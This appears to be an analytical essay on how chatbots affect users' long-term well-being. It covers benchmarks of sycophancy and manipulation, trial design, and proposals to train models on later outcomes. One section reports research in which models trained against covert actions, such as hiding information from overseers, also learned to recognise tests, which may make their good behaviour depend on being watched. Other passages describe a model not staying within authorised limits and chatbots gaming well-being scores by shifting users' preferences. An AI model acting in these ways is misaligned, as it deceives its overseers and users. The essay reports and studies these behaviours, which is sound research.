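HumaneBench tests whether models follow principles such as respecting people's attention, including when they are instructed to disregard those principles. Its developers put 800 scenarios to 14 models, and only GPT-5.1, GPT-5, Claude 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept following the principles when told to disregard them, according to TechCrunch's *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human well-being*. ImpactBench later used HumaneBench's criteria to create longer conversations with a persistent user, in which the newer models it tested avoided the undesirable behaviour only 34.0% of the time. The two tests score replies differently, and a model that does well on one may not do well on the other.

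*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on real user messages to ChatGPT, 322 of them unchanged and another 647 rewritten by language models. It checked the models' replies against rules such as not flattering users, not hiding that the chatbot is an AI, and not offering it as a substitute for human company. Averaged over all the models, replies broke the flattery rule in 54% of the relevant checks and each of the last two rules in 63%.

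These rates don't describe ordinary use either, because the researchers kept only messages that had led at least one older model to break a rule. Two of the researchers also worked on ImpactBench, so the benchmarks are not fully independent. But the ranking hardly changed when they replaced Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge with a model from OpenAI or Google.

Every such list of rules contains a view about how people ought to live. EUDAIMONIA counts it as a fault when a chatbot claims to have feelings, although an adult can ask for role-play. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) includes faith and spirituality among seven dimensions of a good life. In a Christian version of that benchmark, models averaged 50 out of 100 on faith, partly because they gave secular, neutral answers, according to Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative*. Many users would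 want those answers. ImpactBench publishes separate results for each metric, so people can ignore the metrics they disagree with.

### Capability has risen faster than good conduct

Over the same months, models became much more capable. The best reported score on ARC-AGI-3, an ARC Prize Foundation test in which models must work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles, rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. These scores can't be compared directly with ImpactBench scores because the scales are unrelated, and ImpactBench has published only one round of results, so there is no trend to compare either.

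The trend on EUDAIMONIA is partly encouraging. The lowest rate of broken rules fell from 27.2% for a model released in April 2026 to 13.8% for xAI's Grok 4.7 in September. Grok 3, released 19 months before Grok 4.7, had the highest rate of all, at 67.3%. Grok 4.7 also did best on longer conversations that the researchers had kept secret, so xAI can't have achieved its low rate just by training on the published questions.

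But the more capable models didn't behave better. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra beat Grok 4.7 on general tests but broke more of EUDAIMONIA's rules. Giving models more time to reason before they replied made no difference. In ImpactBench, Anthropic's larger model, Claude Opus 5, did slightly worse than Claude Sonnet 5 in both columns. Huang and colleagues conclude that these faults come from how developers train models to treat people, not from a lack of intelligence. If so, developers can correct them, as xAI seems to have done, but only with deliberate effort.

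A developer can also hold back a model because of how it behaves. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Those tests concerned obedience, not users' welfare, so they don't show whether the model would have been good for people.

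### When a model recognises a test

Test results are harder to trust when a model can tell a test from real use. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from the people in charge. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Further experiments showed that such reasoning made covert actions less common, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising tests.

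Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave their simulated users typing errors and a casual manner, but could not establish whether the models detected that the users were simulated. Detection could bias the results in either direction. A model might behave better because the conversation looks like a test, or it might produce the misconduct that the researchers seem to be looking for.

### Five kinds of evidence

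Even genuine good behaviour may not lead to good outcomes. GPT Tutor gave hints instead of answers, which is close to the behaviour ImpactBench would reward, but the Turkish pupils who used it learned no more than those with textbooks.

If a developer responded to the 1.7% figure by training its chatbot to stop inviting people back, the evidence listed in the table could show whether the change helped anyone.

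| Evidence | What would count as success | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in tests | Fewer invitations in simulated conversations | Real users, long relationships, models that recognise a test |
| Behaviour in use | Fewer invitations in a sample of real conversations | Everything that happens outside the conversation |
| Users' later judgement | More people who say, a month later, that the time was well spent | Harm that people don't notice |
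| Randomised outcomes | Less loneliness than among people who kept the old version | Rare harms, late effects, effects on other people |
| Outcomes after access ends | People who cope at least as well without the chatbot | Benefits that depend on continued use |

Tests are fast and cheap, and a developer can run them before anyone is at risk, but the conversations they use are short. Huang and colleagues found that models broke more rules in conversations of two to five turns than in single replies, and even ImpactBench's six turns reveal little about how an AI companion behaves after someone has confided in it for a year.

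Records of real use would show whether the invitations had disappeared for actual customers. They would probably also show fewer return visits, but the developer could not tell how many people had left because they got what they needed and how many had switched to a rival app that repeatedly prompted them to stay.

Asking people later gives them time to reflect. The developer should email a random sample of users, because a survey inside the app would miss everyone who had stopped using it. People who had been harmed without knowing it would still give good reports, and people cannot report how the month would have gone with a different chatbot.

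A randomised trial provides that comparison, but its results depend on what the researchers measure. If a man who spends less time with the chatbot starts ringing his brother again, the brother benefits too, but the trial misses this because he isn't in it. If the old and new versions differ in several ways, the trial can't show which change helped, so the developer still needs behavioural tests to find out how their behaviour differed.

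Taking the chatbot away shows whether using it has left people better or worse off on their own, as an unaided exam shows what pupils have learned. This test suits a tutor or a companion that is supposed to help people make friends, but not a translation tool, which isn't meant to improve what people can do without it. People may also miss a companion for the first week and be fine by the fourth, so the researchers would have to follow them for long enough to distinguish temporary effects from lasting ones.

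How much evidence a company owes its users depends on what it promises. A company that sells help with spreadsheets can reasonably stop at tests and customer feedback, but one that advertises relief from loneliness is making a claim about outcomes that only a trial can support.

### How many people a trial needs

Chatbots usually have small average effects, and small effects require large trials. For two groups of equal size, the standard approximation is:

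participants per group ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. A trial of this size has *80% power*, meaning a four in five chance of detecting the difference, if it is real, at the usual 5% threshold. The number 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power.

| True difference | Participants per group | Both groups | A result of about this size |
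|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | about 390 | about 780 | Lower satisfaction with other people after three weeks of a sycophantic chatbot |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 3,140 | Less loneliness after two weeks without AI |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 12,560 | The largest effect on emotional health that fits the month-long British trial |

Halving the difference a trial is meant to detect quadruples the number of people it needs. If a fifth of participants drop out before the end, a trial that needs 6,280 people per group has to recruit 7,850 per group.

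Researchers need fewer people if they measure everyone before the trial as well as after it, because much of the variation between people was there at the start and can be adjusted for. The required number is multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two measurements. With a correlation of 0.7, a trial needs about half as many people, or roughly 3,200 per group to detect an effect of 0.05 SD. A trial of that size is expensive for a university but easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

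### Small averages and rare harms

A change of 0.05 SD moves someone from the middle of the group to the 52nd percentile. Nobody would notice that in themselves, but it can still matter across a large population. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users score above the threshold for depression, and the chatbot raises everyone's score by 0.05 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, the share above the threshold rises to about 5.5%, which is roughly half a million more people among 100 million users. Lowering everyone's score by the same amount would move about as many people below the threshold.

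That calculation assumes the effect is real, which is hard to establish when it is so small. If slightly more unhappy people drop out of one group than the other, a trial can show a difference of 0.05 SD even when there is no real effect. Users may also accept a slightly worse mood in return for something else they value, as people do when they take a demanding job.

Averages can also hide serious harm. In another invented case, a companion chatbot raises well-being by 0.1 SD for 95 of every 100 users and lowers it by 1 SD for the other five. The average gain is (95 × 0.1 − 5 × 1) / 100 = 0.045 SD. A large trial would show a small benefit, even though one user in twenty became much worse off.

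Researchers can look for such people by deciding in advance what counts as serious deterioration and comparing how many people in each group meet that definition. This works only if the harm is fairly common. If a chatbot doubles the share of people who get seriously worse from 1% to 2%, a trial needs about 2,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If the share rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the trial needs about 23,500 per group. For harms that rare, complaints, clinicians' reports and searches of real conversations are likely to give the earliest warning, though none of them can prove the cause.

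Benchmarks can hide rare failures in the same way. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) examines HealthBench, a set of 5,000 test conversations about health, and counts 332 that concern mental health. Postpartum depression accounts for 26.8% of those and psychosis for 0.9%, or about three conversations. A model could encourage delusions in all three and its overall score would barely change.

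### When the model changes

A trial tests the system that its participants used, and developers rarely leave a system unchanged for long. Recruiting people, giving them a month with a chatbot and following them for three more months takes most of a year. If a trial had shown that Grok 3 made lonely people lonelier, that result would be weak evidence about Grok 4.7, whose replies break EUDAIMONIA's rules about a fifth as often. Reassuring results go out of date just as quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's manner within days without changing the model's name.

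Developers could keep the evidence current by leaving a random group of willing users on the old version at each update, as OpenAI could have done with GPT-4o. OpenAI's A/B tests already divide users this way, so the extra work would be to wait a few months and ask users about their lives.

Benchmarks can help developers decide when a full trial is worth repeating. If a trial found that people became less lonely when a chatbot stopped inviting them back, and a test after the next update showed that the invitations had returned, the developer would have good reason to run the trial again. Results about a particular feature may also stay valid longer than results about a product. The British researchers varied a chatbot's warmth without changing the underlying model, so their findings could hold for a newer model that is equally warm, although researchers would need to test this.

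## The proposal to train models for long-term well-being

Benchmarks and trials can show a developer that a chatbot is serving people badly, but they don't fix it. In a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Anderson and colleagues propose changing what chatbots learn from. They call on companies to offer at least one widely available mode that is trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. Users would have to switch it on, and companies could leave the ordinary chatbot as it is.

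Users would also choose a role for the chatbot. A concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks a problem through with the user, and a coach challenges the user when it matters. If someone wants a message that ends a friendship, the concierge writes it, the collaborator asks what the friend should understand from it, and the coach may ask whether the friend knows what went wrong. A coach that disagrees would have to give a brief reason based on the evidence or the user's stated goals. The user could overrule it or change its role.

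### What single-reply training rewards

Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot about ambiguous romantic signals. Suppose a man is seeing a woman who takes days to answer his messages. He asks the chatbot what this means, and it tells him she is probably busy and he shouldn't overthink it. That is a sensible answer on the first evening, but after six weeks of such answers he may still not have asked her how she feels.

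Suppose 65% of raters prefer this answer to one that asks him what he has noticed and what he could say to her. If a chatbot initially gives each answer half the time, training it under the rule described earlier, with a strength (β) of 5, makes it reassure him about 96% of the time. If he asks 20 times, he will get the other answer less than once on average. Each rater made a defensible choice between two replies, but nobody rated the 20 replies together.

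### Credit assignment

The obvious remedy is to train on what happened to the man in the end, but this requires *credit assignment*, or working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result. A chess program has the same problem when it loses after 40 moves, but it can play millions of games, and only the moves affect the result. The man's romance ends only once, and how it ends depends on the woman, his friends' advice and his own nerve, as well as on what the chatbot wrote.

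If a developer varies the replies at random, the other causes average out, but only over a large number of people. Suppose the questioning style raises the share of users who see their situation clearly a month later from 40% to 42%. The developer would need about 9,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and would still not know which replies had helped. A labeller, by contrast, can compare two replies in a minute or so. Anderson and colleagues argue that training therefore drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful.

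### Three kinds of training signal

The easiest alternative is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being. In the man's case, a reply might score well if it helped him live with not knowing, invited him to consider the woman's side, or comforted him without endorsing his theory about her. Another model could do the scoring in seconds. *Positive Alignment* suggests similar short-term signs, such as whether a person feels more capable and more in charge of their choices. Researchers would first have to check whether these signs predict how people fare later.

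Even a valid marker can backfire if the developer adds up the points. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus at every step can favour longer runs. If each perspective-taking question earns 0.1 points, a conversation with 40 questions earns 4 points and one with 10 earns 1. A marker chosen to make the man less dependent would then reward the chatbot for keeping him talking. Averaging the points over the replies would remove that incentive.

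A more expensive option is to train a model to read part of a conversation and predict how things will turn out for the user. Training it requires real outcomes for some conversations, but it can then score many others.

The signal that takes the most effort to collect comes from comparing users' whole histories with the chatbot. Evaluators would prefer a series of conversations that ended in clarity to one that ended with the user wishing he had seen the truth sooner. This avoids having to decide which reply made the difference, but it requires following both users for weeks. A single comparison is also weak evidence about the chatbot, since one user may have less to regret simply because the woman he was seeing liked him.

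Anderson and colleagues would use such signals alongside separate targets for helpfulness and truthfulness, with explicit limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) also proposes turning long-term measures into either rewards or constraints. The choice matters because a chatbot that only lost reward when users' skills faded could make up the loss by being more pleasant. A constraint would rule that out.

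### Potential-based shaping

Rewarding early signs of a good outcome can distort what a system learns. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a football-playing program that earns a bonus for touching the ball. It may learn to touch the ball again and again instead of trying to win. In 1999, Ng and colleagues proved that one kind of early reward avoids this. A *potential*, Φ(s), scores how promising a situation s is. Moving from s to the next situation, s′, earns an extra reward:

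F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

γ sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. In the example below, γ is 1, so the two count equally. The final reward is 1 if the man says a month later that he sees his situation clearly, and 0 if he doesn't. The potential is a predictor's estimate of the chance that he will say so.

| Stage | Two reassuring replies | Two questioning replies |
|---|---|---|
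| Start | Φ = 0.3 | Φ = 0.3 |
| After the first reply | Φ = 0.2, F = −0.1 | Φ = 0.5, F = +0.2 |
| After the second reply | Φ = 0.1, F = −0.1 | Φ = 0.6, F = +0.1 |
| A month later | Φ = 0, F = −0.1 | Φ = 0, F = −0.6 |
| Final reward | 0 | 1 |
| Total | −0.3 | 0.7 |

Shaping gives the chatbot a signal right after its first reply. The totals still differ by exactly 1, as they would without shaping, because every prediction after the start is added once and subtracted once. The best behaviour therefore stays the same even if the predictor is wrong, provided that the potential is zero at the end, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains. A bad predictor can still slow learning.

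The sources differ on whether developers may improve the predictor during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a proof that the guarantee still holds when the predictor changes. *Length Value Model* (2026), which applies shaping to language models, recommends keeping the predictor fixed because the standard guarantee does not directly cover one that changes along with the model.

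Shaping helps when rewards are delayed. Developers still have to specify the objective separately, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the final reward were 1 if the man still used the chatbot a month later. The same formula would then give early rewards for replies that made him dependent, and the chatbot would learn more quickly to write them.

Shaping also can't replace the follow-up. If nobody asks the man how things turned out, the final reward disappears and both columns add up to −0.3, so training favors neither style. A developer could reward high predictions directly, but the chatbot would then be learning to raise the predictions rather than to help the man, and Goodhart's law would apply.

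### What researchers have trained so far

No published study appears to have trained a chatbot on people's later well-being and then measured whether its users were better off, though two experiments come fairly close. Denton and colleagues wrote in 2026 that evidence on long-term effects had "yet to be systematically translated" into training.

*RLHS* (2025) showed evaluators the simulated consequences of a chatbot's advice before they judged it. Across three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, training on these judgments served users' interests better than training on immediate feedback, and users remained highly satisfied. The method avoids waiting for real outcomes, but it depends on how realistic the simulation is. The paper acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture long, complicated chains of events, which would include a romance.

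In the second experiment, the team that proposed the well-being mode compared popular human replies to 1,280 Reddit posts with replies from three leading models of late 2025 (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*). An AI judge classed between 91% and nearly 100% of the models' replies as comforting and supportive of the person's own judgement, compared with 46% of the human replies. People were more likely than the models to challenge the poster or give purely practical help.

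Training a small open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on the human replies did not solve the problem, because the model learned to disagree but often did so harshly. Where the human had challenged someone constructively, 57 to 68% of the model's replies were cynical. The best of 13 training methods had two stages. The model first imitated AI-written replies that took the same approach as a human adviser, then practised while another model scored the quality of its advice.

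In a blind test, 159 people with experience of giving advice compared the new model with the original. When they considered what the poster would want now, they had a 49.5% chance of ranking the new model higher. When they considered what would help in the longer term, the chance was 56.3%, with a plausible range of 52.4% to 60.1%. A developer may therefore be able to improve advice without making it less appealing.

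But the raters were predicting what would help strangers, and nobody checked whether it did. The raters also saw slightly more potential for harm in the new model's replies (0.21 points on a 1–7 scale), whereas the AI judges had seen less, so a company that relied only on the AI judges would have missed this.

### Two broader programmes

Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, identify a similar problem but look beyond personal advice and also worry about lost skills, professional identity and effects on whole communities. They want all alignment research to look further ahead, and they treat training as only one place to intervene. Anderson and colleagues describe a product that a company could build, while Denton and colleagues mostly set out the risks and the research needed.

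They also draw a warning from social media. When platforms moved from counting clicks to pursuing "long-term value", most measured that value by whether users stayed. An addictive product does well on this measure. A company could make the same mistake with a well-being mode by treating renewed subscriptions as proof that the mode works.

*Positive Alignment* is more ambitious. Its contributors, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want human flourishing to guide every stage of development, starting with the text from which a model first learns. They cite evidence that later training can change the habits acquired in that first stage only superficially, although they add that explicit written principles counteract this fairly well. If the change is superficial, a mode that alters only the later training may not hold up under pressure.

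The proposals also differ on who should set the goals. Anderson and colleagues leave most of the choice to the individual user, with limits to protect other people. *Positive Alignment* proposes giving communities a say as well, with many separate bodies overseeing the systems. Denton and colleagues leave the question open but insist that developers state whose welfare they are pursuing and over what period.

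### Users as judges of their own good

The man knows things about his romance that he has not typed. He may already know that it is failing and want one kind sentence so that he can sleep. A coach that withholds that sentence is being paternalistic, because it overrides his choice for his own good, and it has less information than he does. People also tend to resist heavy-handed guidance, so the coaching may not work. The best model that Kumar and colleagues trained still pushed back in 6.4% of cases where an AI judge thought no challenge was called for.

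Anderson and colleagues reply that the mode is optional. Someone who asks for a coach, like someone who hires a personal trainer, has judged what is good for them. *Positive Alignment* similarly distinguishes "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition", in which others set a person's goals. This is a good answer as long as the user's wishes are consistent.

The harder case is a man who chooses the coach on Sunday and overrides it at midnight on Tuesday. If the override always works, the coach gives way just when he wanted it to be firm. If it doesn't, the company is enforcing one of his wishes against another. He could decide in advance how many times the coach should repeat a concern before it gives way, provided he can always turn it off.

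### A company's definition of a good life

Even a willing user has to accept somebody's idea of progress. A man may stay in an unhappy marriage for his children or his faith, and one coach might see him as loyal while another sees him as stuck. Reasonable people disagree about such cases, but a single company's answer could reach hundreds of millions of users. The company also has an incentive to define progress in a way that makes its product look good.

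Anderson and colleagues would tie the coach to goals that users state themselves and require companies to disclose what each mode optimises, so that auditors can check it. They could add that training on instant approval also assumes a view of what is good for people, which companies seldom have to defend. They admit that labels and default settings would still steer users.

Their reply works best for concrete goals. If the man's goal is to tell the woman by June how he feels, the company can ask him whether he did, and it doesn't need a theory of the good life to do that. The reply is weaker for general questionnaires, because somebody has to decide which questions to ask and how much each one counts.

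The coaching can also change a person's goals. After three months the man may care less about romance and be pleased about it, though the change would have dismayed him at the start. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve, and suggests there may be no definitive answer. Publishing the goal lets users reject it at the start, but it doesn't settle whether to judge the result by their earlier preferences or their later ones.

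### Follow-up as surveillance

To learn how the romance ended, a company has to link intimate conversations to later facts about the same person. Some of those facts concern the woman, who never consented. If the company goes out of business, the records can be sold. And if only contented users answer the follow-up questions, the company will have invaded people's privacy and still have misleading data.

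Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up must be voluntary and collect as little data as possible. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one way to do this with eight people over two weeks. A browser extension prompted them to rate some of their chatbot conversations immediately, and again when an email suggested they had acted on the advice. Their browsing history stayed on their computers unless they agreed to share the part between the two ratings.

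On average, the second rating came 44 hours after the first. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 conversations with both ratings, and fell in 32 of those 40. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that it had been repealed. A rating given on the spot can miss errors like this. The study's eight participants are too few to show how common such reversals of trust are, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not use the ratings to train a model.

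Even this careful system had to read people's email to know when to ask. A company could collect much less data by sending volunteers a single question a month later, and it would need thousands of volunteers rather than all its users. It would still have to find out whether the people who didn't answer had fared worse than those who did.

### Gaming a well-being score

A chatbot trained to raise a well-being score may learn to change people's answers without improving their lives. It could steer them towards easy goals or persuade them they had made the right choice. Regret is an especially risky target, because someone a chatbot has convinced of a falsehood may never regret it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* shows that common training methods can reward a system for influencing what its users want. Longer training horizons could make this worse by giving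 the chatbot weeks to influence them.

Kumar and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. They had one AI judge pick the best of 64 replies and a second judge score the same picks. The second judge's scores showed only 56% as much improvement in quality as the first's, and only 28% as much improvement in how well the reply's approach matched a human adviser's.

Supporters can answer that companies already optimise scores that a chatbot can game, and do so with less scrutiny. The limits on manipulation that Anderson and colleagues propose would help if developers could detect it reliably. Developers could also keep some outcomes out of training and use them as a check. If a chatbot learns from users' reports of clarity, a trial could check whether those users sleep better or see more of their friends. If reported clarity rises and nothing else improves, the developer should doubt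 that the score reflects a real benefit.

### Redesigning the product instead

Companies can change a product much faster than a model. They can write instructions for a coach, suggest breaks or limit late-night sessions, and reverse any of these changes within hours if something goes wrong. Regulators can also inspect a break reminder more easily than a reward model. On this view, a company should use these tools before trying to train a model for something as uncertain as well-being.

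Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval will keep working against its instructions. The British companion trial supports this claim, because simulated users could persuade a chatbot to abandon its written instructions. A chatbot coach that gives up its role so easily is of little use to someone who keeps asking for reassurance.

Steering vectors are another option, between instructions and retraining. The British researchers used one to control a chatbot's warmth, and Kumar and colleagues tried the same approach with advice. Steering their model away from sycophancy raised the share of justified challenges only from 16% to 20%, while steering it towards constructive challenge raised the share to 39%. Steering did not reliably improve the quality of the advice, so training probably matters for what the coach says. Product design is still the better tool for a problem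 such as endless sessions, which a company can end without retraining the model.

### People who would never switch it on

An optional coaching mode may attract mainly reflective people who were already at low risk. A man who believes his neighbours are spying on him, and whose chatbot agrees, has no reason to ask for a coach. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between three chatbots, more than half picked the sycophantic one. A company could also use the optional mode as an excuse to leave its ordinary chatbot unchanged, arguing that anyone who came to harm could have chosen the other mode.

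This is the proposal's most serious practical weakness, because making the mode compulsory would revive the objection that it is paternalistic. Anderson and colleagues offer a partial answer. They want the well-being mode to check for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, disrupted sleep or growing certainty based on weak evidence, and then to slow down, point out the pattern and ask whether the user would like a different role. A company could run the same checks in its ordinary chatbot and offer the well-being mode to people who had never looked for it. But it would then be monitoring users without their consent, and some of those most at risk would decline the offer.

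A company could instead set a minimum standard for everyone and offer coaching only to users who want it. A model can refuse to confirm a delusion, for example, without a theory of the good life or a record of what the user does next month. It would need much more to judge whether a man should give up on a woman who rarely writes back, and he can choose whether he wants a chatbot's help with that.
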